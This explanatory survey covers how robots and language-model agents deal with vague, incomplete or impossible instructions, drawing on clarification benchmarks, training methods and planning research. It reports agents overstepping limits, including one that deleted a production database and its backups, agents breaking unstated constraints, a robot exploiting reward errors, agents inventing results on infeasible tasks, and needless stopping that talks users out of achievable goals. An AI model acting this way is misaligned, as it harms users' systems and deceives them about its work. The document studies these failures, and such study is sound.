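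Learning from examples takes a lot of data. In the hardest version of the pick-and-place task, the robot scored 0.78 after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, but 0.02 after training on 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. The network sometimes gave high rewards to states that its training data hadn't covered, and the robot then learned to exploit the error.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data, and under some technical conditions, the method does as well as the behaviour allows. The main condition is that future users behave like those in the data. For example, a network trained on people who confuse switches has learned nothing about people who think robots can climb ladders. The experiments used only simulated demonstrators, whose true rewards were easy to record. With real users, researchers would probably have to assign the goals, and people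 may pursue an assigned goal differently from one of their own.

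## How language-model agents handle incomplete instructions

A language-model agent receives its objective as a sentence, such as "clean up my desktop". It has no reward function or list of fluents, and usually no separate record of what the user believes. It has to work out what the user means from the conversation, the files it can open, and what the model learned in training about what people usually want.

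In the formal methods, a robot can ask only about things it has fluents for. A language model's background knowledge helps with this problem, because a model trained on many descriptions of people making tea can identify the leaves, water and milk as relevant without anyone listing them.

But language-model agents lack the guarantees that come with those methods. Nobody can prove that a language model's guess will lead to an acceptable plan, or look up which beliefs the model attributes to the user. An agent that knows what people usually want may still not know what a particular user wrongly assumes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. The user meant it to stay there, but the instruction didn't enforce this.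 The agent deleted the company's production database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the desktop request as an example of a task that an assistant might misunderstand and carry out by deleting all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask questions as appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

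Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company calls the "final authority" on its vision for Claude models. The document warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. The same surely applies to OpenAI's models, so these documents are evidence of what the developers want, and only tests can show what the agents do. The documents also leave a lot to the model's judgement, since "as appropriate" doesn't specify when a question is worth interrupting the user for.

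### When a question is worth asking

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *LHAW* that an ideal agent asks a question when the expected value of the information outweighs the drawbacks of asking. A question interrupts the user and delays the work, and too many make the user lose confidence in the agent.

To turn this into a rule, let p be the probability of the likeliest reading of the instruction, L the loss from acting on the wrong reading, and c the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

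(1 − p)·L > c

Suppose an agent told to clean up a desktop finds 200 old files. It estimates a 70% chance that the user wants them deleted and a 30% chance that the user wants them in an archive folder. Asking the user counts as a loss of 1. If deletion is permanent and deleting files the user wanted to keep counts as a loss of 10, the expected loss from deleting without asking is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent should ask. If deleted files go to a recycle bin and the mistake counts as a loss of only 2, the expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the agent should delete them. To delete without asking, the agent needs to be at least 90% sure in the first case and 50% sure in the second.

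The agent may also have a better option than acting on the most likely reading. If archiving files that the user wanted deleted causes a loss of 0.5, archiving has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. This is less than the loss from asking, even when deletion is permanent. An agent that prefers actions it can undo will therefore need to ask fewer questions.

Answers don't always help, either. If half of them are too vague to settle anything and the agent then deletes the files anyway, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, compared with 3 for deleting without asking. Asking wouldn't be worthwhile if fewer than one in three answers were useful.

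In formal planning, the probabilities in such a calculation come from an explicit model of the user. A language model can state a probability, but nothing ensures that the interpretations it rates 70% likely are right 70% of the time. KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that plan with a language model, addressed this by calibrating the model on tasks with known answers. Engineers chose a cut-off so that the plans scoring above it would include the right one in, say, 85% of cases. On a new task, the robot kept every plan above the cut-off and asked for help if more than one was left. The 85% rate holds on average if the new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. A successor, Introspective Planning (2024), had the model look up reasoning about similar cases before scoring the plans, which reduced unnecessary questions. But the number of plans left doesn't depend on the stakes, so a robot that was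 equally unsure about two mugs and two medicines would be equally likely to ask for help.

### Higher stakes barely change what agents do

Agents following the rule should ask more when a mistake would do more damage. Ji and colleagues tested this with UnderSpecBench, which covers 69 kinds of routine work on software systems, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The system and the correct action stay the same across versions, but the wording varies in how clearly it states the intended action, how exactly it identifies the target, and whether it places the operation on a contained system or on a shared or production one.

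After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state to check whether the agent did what the user intended, changed the wrong thing, or did more than the task required. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4 in several *harnesses*, the software that runs a model as an agent by supplying its context and carrying out its commands. The agents could run any command without asking for confirmation.

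When the agents acted, they crossed at least one boundary in 56 to 68% of runs, depending on the combination of model and harness. The paper's abstract presents these figures as shares of all runs, but the full results show that they exclude runs in which the agent did nothing. With those runs included, agents crossed a boundary in 27 to 46% of runs.

Agents did the most harm when the target was vague. When the instruction named the exact target, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", this fell to 9%, and the agent changed something it shouldn't have in 75%. The agents typically picked a plausible candidate from what they could see and acted on it. Even with an exact target, the agent did more than the task required in 31% of the runs in which it acted.

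Higher stakes barely changed how agents behaved. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones, and the quality of their actions was nearly the same. Outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%.

Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives an agent something specific to ask, such as which branch the user means, whereas danger doesn't identify a missing fact. This is plausible, but it doesn't justify guessing, because danger is a reason to ask about the branch.

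The test of stakes was fairly weak because it had only two levels. The instructions with vaguer intent also contained hints of a production system, and agents acted on those in 59% of runs, compared with 72% for the clearest instructions. Some of that difference may reflect caution about consequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness also asked slightly more often when the stakes were higher, in 47% of runs compared with 42%.

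How often an agent asks the user depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek V4 asked in under 2% of runs. It acted much more often than the others, so it had both the highest share of fully correct runs (37%) and the highest share that crossed a boundary (46%). Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs in one harness and 45% in another. The harness also matters. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 11% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Two of the three models are small and cheap, so larger models might do better.

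### What agents gain by asking

Pu and colleagues measured how much a user's answers help agents complete tasks with missing information. They took tasks from three existing benchmarks, covering tool use, office work and code repair, and removed one or two pieces of information from each. They ran agents on the altered tasks to see which gaps mattered. Some gaps made every attempt fail, while others did no harm because the agents could infer what was missing. The final set has 285 tasks. The agents could question a simulated user, a language model that was given the missing information and answered only questions about it.

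Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the tool-use tasks without questions and 78% with them, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts worked. It had solved all the original tasks, before information was removed, but the researchers had picked tasks that it and two other models could do. It would probably have failed a few of the originals if it had tried them again, so the missing information may not account for the whole drop.

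GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points by asking questions, but Sonnet needed fewer than half as many. GPT-5.2 asked something in 97% of its runs. Asking that often looks wasteful on the tool-use tasks, but on the code repairs GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, the best result of any model. Sonnet asked in only 11% of its code-repair runs and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

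The researchers also changed what they told Sonnet about the user, which in effect changed the downside of asking a question. This table shows the results for 300 runs on the tool-use tasks. The gain is the increase in the average share of each task that Sonnet completed.

| What Sonnet was told about the user | Questions asked | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 |
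| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy with other work, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting there, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

Extra questions helped less and less. Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, but going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3. Sonnet also asked more often when the missing information mattered, averaging 0.99 questions per run when the gap was critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was harmless and the user was busy.

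So a model can adjust its questions to the burden they put on the user when someone tells it how. The note about the busy user included an explicit instruction to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, so this experiment doesn't show that Sonnet would consider that burden without being told to. Pu and colleagues leave combining the value of an answer with the burden of a question for later work.

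The researchers also left out an important kind of gap, in which the shortened instruction still makes sense but means something different. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", the agent has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The researchers removed such cases because they wanted tasks that were incomplete rather than merely different, but a user who forgets to mention an age limit gives the agent this kind of instruction.

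### Gaps that stop the work and gaps that don't

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) includes instructions with gaps that an agent could easily overlook. It adapts 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio, scheduling meetings and setting file permissions. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The context includes which data source to use, and the constraints include which files and tools are off limits.

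The study ran five models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, three times on each version, for 20,160 runs in all. A run was *complete* if it did the intended work, and *compliant* if it kept to all the intended constraints, including any the instruction left out. It counted as a success only if it was both.

| Version of the task | Complete | Compliant | Success | Agent asked | Estimated success with answers |
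|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

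On average, unclear or missing goals reduced task completion by 57 percentage points, and gaps in the context reduced it by 51. Unclear or missing constraints reduced completion by only 2 points but compliance by 73. When the constraints were missing rather than unclear, the agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with full instructions, but they broke at least one constraint in every task they finished.

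Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as incomplete. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that asked a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of that task. Estimated success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints are missing.

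Answers would have been just as useful when a constraint was missing as when the goal was. With full instructions, the runs that asked a question would have succeeded about 65% of the time. But only 4.9% of runs asked, so those that asked and would have succeeded made up just 3.2% of all runs. An agent with no goal soon gets stuck, which is a natural moment to ask. A missing constraint doesn't stop the agent, so it finishes the work without noticing the gap. The rule for asking gives it little reason to ask, because it sees only one reading of the instruction and estimates its chance of being wrong as close to zero.

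This would also explain a difference between the two benchmarks. In Pu and colleagues' tool-use tasks, asking questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on tasks with missing constraints from 37% to 78%. Many of those constraints were details the agent needed to produce the right result, such as a budget or a cut-off date, whereas those in AM-Bench mostly limit what the agent may look at while it works.

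The agents don't deserve blame for every broken constraint. The full instructions for scheduling a meeting ban protected profiles, and the description of the tool that opens one warns that it exposes private information. The version with missing constraints omits the ban and the warning, and even tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opens the profile is following its instructions. The compliance rate of 4.7% therefore shows how completely agents depend on users to state such limits, more than it shows recklessness.

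Vague instructions can be more dangerous than obviously incomplete ones. The agents asked for clarification in 32% of runs when the goal was missing but in only 13% when it was ambiguous. As a result, their estimated success rate if their questions are answered is higher for missing goals, although their observed success rate is lower. Pu and colleagues similarly found that replacing a file name with "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting it sometimes led them to notice that something was missing.

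An agent that leaves a task unfinished isn't necessarily being careful. When the goal was missing, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness had 112 runs in which it kept to the constraints but didn't finish the task. It asked a question in 55 of those runs and didn't ask one in the other 57.

The harness again made a big difference, but its effect depended on the model. On incomplete tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions in 47% of its runs in a harness called NullClaw and only 3% in one called OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 11% of its runs in NullClaw and 19% in OpenClaw. A developer who wants an agent to ask more therefore has to test the particular combination of model and harness.

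The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions but the lowest on average without them. Adding the estimated benefit of answers doesn't change the order. These are some of the most recent results on the subject, since GPT-5.6 Sol began to appear in ChatGPT in July 2026, but Huang and colleagues didn't test Anthropic's or Google's models or the newer GPT-6 Astra.

### Rewarding questions that narrow down the goal

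Developers can also train models to ask better questions, if they can measure how good a question is. In Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, the measure is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. Write G for the goal, x for the conversation so far, Q for a question and A for the answer. The *expected information gain* of the question is

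H(G | x) − E[H(G | x, Q, A)]

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one goal is certain, and E is the average over the answers the user might give. In the desktop example, probabilities of 70% and 30% give an entropy of −0.7·log 0.7 − 0.3·log 0.3, or about 0.61. An answer to "Do you want these files deleted or archived?" would reduce the entropy to zero, so the expected gain from asking is 0.61, while asking "Could you tell me more?" might gain very little.

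An agent can't calculate this average over every possible goal and answer. In training, however, the researchers know the true goal, G\*, so they can measure how much likelier a language model considers it after an actual exchange. The reward is

R = (1/n)·[log P(G\* | x, Q, A) − log P(G\* | x)]

where n is the length of the goal in *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that a model reads. Ignoring this division, an answer that reveals that the user wants the files archived earns log 1 − log 0.3, or about 1.20, while one that confirms deletion earns only 0.36. Weighted by their probabilities, the two average 0.61, which is the expected gain again. Asking nothing earns zero, and a pointless exchange can earn less than zero if it distracts the model from the goal.

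The researchers used this reward to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as a *clarifier* that works alongside a separate agent. Whenever the agent uses a tool, the clarifier looks at the result and decides whether to ask the user a question. In training, the clarifier proposes several questions for the same situation, and a simulated user answers each one. Training then makes the questions with above-average rewards more likely. The simulated user reveals details only in response to specific questions, because otherwise the clarifier could earn high rewards with vague ones.

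The clarifier was trained only on the shop setting, then tested on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks in simulated customer service. Across five agents, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B, it raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while adding only 0.3 steps per task. An ordinary Qwen3-8B model in the same role asked questions about twice as often and slightly lowered the success rate.

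These gains are small, but there was little room for larger ones in the case the researchers examined most closely. A Qwen3-8B agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the clarifier's help, and only 18% with the full details from the start, so almost all its failures had causes other than vague instructions.

One experiment was meant to show that the reward needs its second term, log P(G\* | x), but the result is hard to interpret. When the researchers removed the term, success fell from 17.8% to 12.8%. But the term is the same for every question proposed in a given situation, and training only compares questions within a group. Removing it should therefore make no difference, unless the two versions treated the option of asking nothing differently. The drop may be due to such a detail or to chance.

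The reward also doesn't depend on the stakes, so the question about the old files earns the same amount whether deletion is permanent or easy to undo. A clarifier trained this way can learn which questions are informative, but something else has to determine when the information is worth an interruption. Deng and colleagues similarly suggest that the agent or some external controller should weigh the benefit of a question against the burden on the user.

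### Rewarding the decision to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train a single model to decide both when and what to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, is for answering questions rather than carrying out tasks. In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that was instructed but not trained to clarify asked "Could you provide more context?", got no useful information and gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

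The model earns a reward for the accuracy of its final answer and two further rewards. One scores each question by the information in the user's reply:

IG = log P(y\* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y\* | conversation without the reply)

Here y\* is the correct answer. If the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8, IG is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers limit IG to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3 before adding it to the total.

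The probabilities come from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. Deng and colleagues instead use the model they are training, so their measure shifts as the model learns. When Li and colleagues tried this, the accuracy of the final answers fell from 0.795 to 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deng and colleagues' clarifier may have the same problem, but its task and training are different, so this would be worth testing.

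The other reward depends on whether the user's question really was ambiguous, according to labels in the training data:

| The user's question | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

This is a version of the rule for asking with the penalties fixed in advance. If a model assigns probability q to a question being ambiguous, asking earns 0.6q − 0.3 on average and staying silent earns −0.3q. Ignoring the other rewards, asking is better when q is above one third. The threshold would be one half if silence on a clear question earned +0.3 instead of 0, so this asymmetry encourages asking. The threshold is the same whether the consequences of a wrong answer would be trivial or serious.

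Li and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them mainly on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The table below shows how removing each reward affected the larger model. Accuracy is the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Training | Accuracy | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
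| Without the information reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The reward for when to ask affects how often the model asks far more than the information reward does, while the information reward makes the model's questions more useful. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

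On PACIFIC, roughly three in five of the full method's clarifying questions would still be unnecessary. Only about 16% of the dataset's questions are ambiguous, and for every 1,000 questions in the dataset, the model would ask for clarification about 140 times when it needed to and 218 times when it didn't. It asked less often on general-knowledge questions from outside its training, 6 to 9% of the time.

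Both training methods rely on a simulated user who knows exactly what they want and can say so when asked. Neither set of experiments includes a user with false beliefs about the agent. For example, a user who wrongly believes that an agent can reach only the staging copy of a database could answer all its questions about the task correctly and still never mention the real database.

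## Telling the user that the intent cannot be met

An agent cannot fulfill some requests, however many questions it asks. A tourist may insist on crossing a closed bridge, or a user may want good tea when there are only poor leaves in the house. The agent then has to notice the problem, stop, and explain it well enough for the user to decide what to do next.

### Four kinds of "cannot"

An intent can fail in four ways, and the user needs to hear something different each time.

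| What went wrong | Example | What the robot could tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| The stated objective is impossible | There is no tea in the house | "We're out of tea. Would you like coffee?" |
| The stated objective is possible, but an unstated requirement that the user has confirmed is not | The good leaves have run out | "I can make tea, but only with the poor leaves." |
| Each requirement is possible, but not all of them together | Good tea takes ten minutes, and the user has to leave in five | "I can make good tea in ten minutes or ordinary tea now." |
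| The robot has failed and doesn't know whether the task is possible | The robot has dropped the tin of good leaves twice | "I keep dropping the tin. Could you pass it to me?" |

If the robot says "impossible" when it has only dropped a tin, the user may needlessly give up on having tea. The user may also tell the robot to try again if it says "I failed" when there is no tea in the house.

If a requirement the user confirmed prevents the robot from meeting the intent, the robot should tell the user which one, because the user may have confirmed it based on a false belief. For example, a user who insisted that the robot use the ladder can drop that requirement after learning that the robot can't climb but can reach the good leaves with its arm.

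### What a planner can prove

If a task has finitely many states, a planner can in principle search through everything the robot could do. If that search finds no plan for the stated goal, the goal is impossible. If it finds plans for the goal but none that also meet the confirmed requirements, the planner can test those requirements separately and in combination to see whether one is impossible or several conflict. The formal methods stop when they have such a proof. If the planner runs out of time, it has not proved that the task is impossible, so the robot should report only that it hasn't found a way.

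Hybrid planning problems combine discrete choices with quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a battery. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) points out that these problems are undecidable in general, so no program can determine in every case whether the goal can be met.

A proof also holds only for the robot's model of the world. If the robot has wrongly recorded that the cupboard is locked, it can prove that the good leaves are out of reach even though the user can see that the cupboard is open.

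Without a complete model of the task to search, a language-model agent has to judge whether the task is possible from error messages, the tools it can see and what it knows about similar tasks. It can be certain that a task is impossible in a few narrow cases, such as when two tests require different outputs from the same calculation. More often, there may be a way to do the task that it hasn't thought of. It could write a formal description of the task and run a planner on that, but any proof that the task is impossible would then depend on the description being right.

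### When to stop trying

An agent that can't prove anything needs a rule for giving up. Let q be the probability that the task is infeasible, C the cost of carrying on with an infeasible task, and S the cost of stopping when the task was feasible. The agent should report the problem when

q·C > (1 − q)·S

which is the same as q > S / (S + C). With C at 10 and S at 2, the threshold is 2/12, or one in six. This has the same form as the rule for deciding whether to ask a question, and the agent can be fairly confident of success and still have good reason to stop.

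Failed attempts raise q, but how quickly depends on the agent's skill. Suppose the robot initially believes there is a 5% chance that it can't get the tin down. If each attempt would work half the time when the task is feasible, two failures raise q to 17%, just over the threshold. If the robot is clumsy and each attempt would work only one time in ten, it takes thirteen failures to cross the threshold. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so they don't apply to an agent that repeats the same failing command, because it learns little after the first failure.

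The harm from a needless stop also depends on how soon the user can reply. If the user can read the report and reply "try again" within seconds, the harm might be 0.5 instead of 2, and the threshold for stopping falls to about 5%. If the user is asleep and expects the work by morning, stopping could waste the whole night. Carrying on does little harm when the agent is only searching, but much more when it is changing files or is likely to cover up its failure with an invented result.

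### What a useful report contains

For the tourist who wants to cross the old bridge on the way to the museum, a useful report would name the requirement that fails (crossing the bridge), the mistaken belief behind it (that the bridge is open) and the nearest available outcome (a metro trip with stops at the main square and the tower). If the report named only the failed requirement, the tourist might suggest another route that also uses the bridge.

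When a robot can't meet every requirement, the nearest achievable alternative is hard to define. The robot could drop as few requirements as possible, but that treats them all as equally important. Suppose a tourist wants to visit a square and a tower but can't visit both because they are on different branches of the metro. Dropping either one leaves the same number of requirements, and only the tourist knows which matters more, so the robot should offer both options.

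Planning researchers have also studied *excuses*, which are changes to the starting situation that would make a task possible. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2010. An excuse can be the most useful part of a report, since the user may be able to make the change. For example, a robot that can't reach the good tea leaves could say that it could make good tea if the tin were on the counter, and the user might put it there.

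### Correcting the fewest beliefs

To explain a mistaken belief, the robot has to decide which of the user's beliefs to correct. *Model reconciliation*, which Chakraborti and colleagues illustrated with the Fetch robot, represents the robot's model and the user's model as lists of small facts, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". A correction adds or removes one fact in the user's model so that it agrees with the robot's. The robot searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes its own plan optimal in the user's model too.

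The Fetch user doesn't know three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Telling the user only about the tucked arm is enough to make the robot's plan look right. But if the user later learns that the torso must be lowered, and still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no later correction can undo it. A monotonic explanation here needs at least two facts, such as that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

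People seem to explain things in a similar way when they have to be brief. In a later study by Chakraborti and colleagues, participants played a robot in a damaged building and explained their routes to a teammate with an outdated map. The 12 with no length limit mostly marked every difference between the maps. Of the 10 told to use as little information as possible, most marked only the smallest set of differences that was enough to explain the route.

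Another 27 people played the teammate. Each saw 12 maps, could give up a few points for an explanation, and earned points for correctly judging whether the robot's route was the best one. Those who received explanations mostly judged correctly. They also asked for one about a third of the time when the route was already the best on their own map, probably because checking a route is hard. But every route in the study was possible, so the results don't show how people react when a robot says no route exists.

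### Explaining why no plan exists

When no plan can achieve the user's goal, some planners can produce a certificate, a proof of impossibility that another program can check, but these proofs are hard for people to read. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) instead explains the failure by identifying the first necessary step that the robot can't take. In the paper's example, a user orders one taxi for herself and three friends, but a new city rule limits each taxi to two passengers.

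The robot first considers simplified versions of the task that leave out some fluents. If it ignores the limit, one taxi is enough. It then restores the fewest details that make the task impossible, and the user needs to learn those details. This is model reconciliation, except that the corrections now have to make the task impossible in the user's model.

The robot next goes back to a slightly simpler version of the problem that still has a solution and finds its landmarks, the conditions that every successful plan must meet. One landmark is that the taxi holds three passengers. The robot checks the landmarks in order against the version with no solution and reports the first one it can't achieve. The user can follow "A taxi can't carry three passengers" much more easily than a list of failed schedules.

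The same procedure works when the user's conditions make the task impossible. The robot adds a condition such as "go over the old bridge" to the planning problem and explains why the resulting problem can't be solved. It doesn't need to know the user's exact model, as long as that model is one of the simplified versions. The procedure therefore works for a user who hasn't heard of the passenger limit, but not for one who has mixed up two switches, because a simplified version always includes everything the robot can really do.

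Sreedharan and colleagues tested the explanations on people recruited online, who read a dialogue about delivering a package. Of 39 valid participants, 37 preferred one of two short explanations to a list of three failed plans. In a second test with about 60 participants, three quarters chose an explanation that named the unachievable landmark over one that only showed a failed plan. That is only slightly above the two thirds expected by chance, since two of the three options named the landmark.

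The explanations could also be long. On five standard planning domains, they contained between 3 and 13 corrections on average and took from under a second to about six minutes to compute. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes explaining unsolvability as a largely open problem.

### A robot that users can correct

Sometimes the robot's model is the wrong one. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with motor impairments. When the user asks a question such as "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", a small language model looks for the answer in the robot's records.

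The system distinguishes four mistaken beliefs a user may have: that the robot knows a kind of object, that it can see a particular object, that it has a certain skill, or that it can use the skill right now. The system checks for these in a fixed order, and also checks for false alarms, where the robot could do the task all along. Unlike earlier model reconciliation, it doesn't need a full model of the user, because it infers what the user expects from the question itself.

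The user can then disagree. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can answer "But the drawer is actually closed!" and the robot updates its record of the drawer. If the robot can't find a cup, it may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view, or ask the user to steer the arm to the cup. The user can't teach it a new skill or a new kind of object this way.

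Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It was always right when the problem was that the robot hadn't located an object. It correctly explained unmet preconditions 79% of the time and suggested a correct recovery 78% of the time. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. Adding a small dictionary raised accuracy on preconditions from 79% to 92%. A version given the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse.

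One of the researchers graded the answers, as did the language model that wrote them, and their grades agreed closely. People with motor impairments haven't yet tried the system in a study. The system also relies on what the user says about drawers and doors. If the user is wrong, the robot will attempt something impossible, though the attempt may reveal the mistake.

### Talking people out of things that were possible

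An agent that explains its limits well can also persuade people to give up on goals it could have met. Users usually can't check whether a task was possible, so they may never find out that the agent stopped needlessly, whereas the failure tends to show up eventually when an agent carries on with an impossible task. Developers who rely on complaints will therefore probably underestimate S in the stopping rule.

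A true explanation can still mislead the user. Suppose the robot tells the user who suggested the ladder that it can't climb. The user thinks climbing is the only way to reach the good leaves, so they conclude that good tea is impossible and ask for ordinary tea, even though the robot's arm could have reached the leaves. The method for unsolvable tasks avoids this mistake because it starts only after the planner has found no plan, but an agent that explains why one suggested method fails can easily cause it. The agent should make clear whether the outcome is impossible or only the suggested method.

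Suggesting a substitute too early has a similar effect, since a user who is offered coffee may accept it out of politeness or haste. It would help if the agent said how sure it was, what it had tried and whether it had proved that the request couldn't be met. Users also need a way to object. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a question such as "why not do it this way?" as a temporary constraint on the planning problem, so the planner can test the user's idea instead of only justifying the robot's answer.

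### Agents that carry on without the right tools

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents notice that a task has become impossible. Its method, FeasiGen, starts with solvable tasks from four existing benchmarks. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each task, and the researchers then remove every tool that all the successful runs used. This produced 1,036 tasks, such as making a payment without the payment tool.

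Removing a tool doesn't always make a task impossible. Two experienced annotators checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, another tool could do the same job, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary. In two, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up.

The researchers told every model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, to reply "STOP" and name what was missing if it wasn't, and not to use workarounds. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the nine models still carried on in between 23.5% of cases (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model). On simulated customer service, where tasks take many steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on 99.1% of the time. Agents without such instructions might well do worse.

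Carrying on used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early. For GPT-5.5, that meant about 6,000 tokens instead of 1,300. A few thousand wasted tokens cost very little compared with a user's time, so they hardly justify stopping when the agent is unsure. False results and unwanted side effects are better reasons to stop.

More reasoning reduced the rate of carrying on by 14.6 percentage points for two medium-sized Qwen models, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest. Instead of clearly refusing, the largest model sometimes listed outside services the user could try. The scoring counts this as a failure to stop, although a user might find the list useful.

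### A planner and an executor

Cheng and colleagues also split the work between a *planner* model, which works out what the task requires, and an *executor* model, which uses the tools. They report that this reduced the average rate of carrying on from 54.6% to 17.5%, but both numbers are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first working alone and then as the executor with GPT-5.5 as the planner. GPT-5.5 alone had a rate of 23.5%, so much of the improvement may come from giving the decision to a model with better judgment.

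Other pairs give stronger evidence that planning first helps. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned for GPT-5.5, the pair carried on in 7.3% of cases, less often than either model alone. The best pair, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B planning for GPT-OSS-120B, carried on in only 2.6% of cases, while Qwen alone did so in 57.8%. Listing the required tools before using any probably makes a missing one easier to spot.

However, the pairs worked only on infeasible tasks, where a planner that always said "STOP" would get a perfect score. The researchers didn't measure how often the pairs stopped needlessly. They calculated a combined score for each pair, but the results for feasible tasks came from the executor working alone. Single models completed 50% to 60% of the original, feasible tasks on average, but the paper doesn't report how many of the failures were needless stops.

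This gap could reverse the conclusion. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are infeasible, and the penalties are again 10 for carrying on with an infeasible task and 2 for stopping needlessly. The best pair would carry on less often than GPT-5.5 alone, which would lower its total penalty by about 209. But that advantage would disappear if the pair needlessly stopped on 105 more feasible tasks than GPT-5.5 did (about 12% of the 900).

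### Inventing a way to finish

Agents that carry on with an infeasible task often make something up. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 of the infeasible tasks they counted as completed, and in 91 the agent had answered without using any of the required tools. They suggest that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. That may explain some cases, but in all four benchmarks their count of "completed" tasks equals the number of tasks on which each model carried on. The count therefore seems to include wrong answers, and it can't show how often the models answered from memory.

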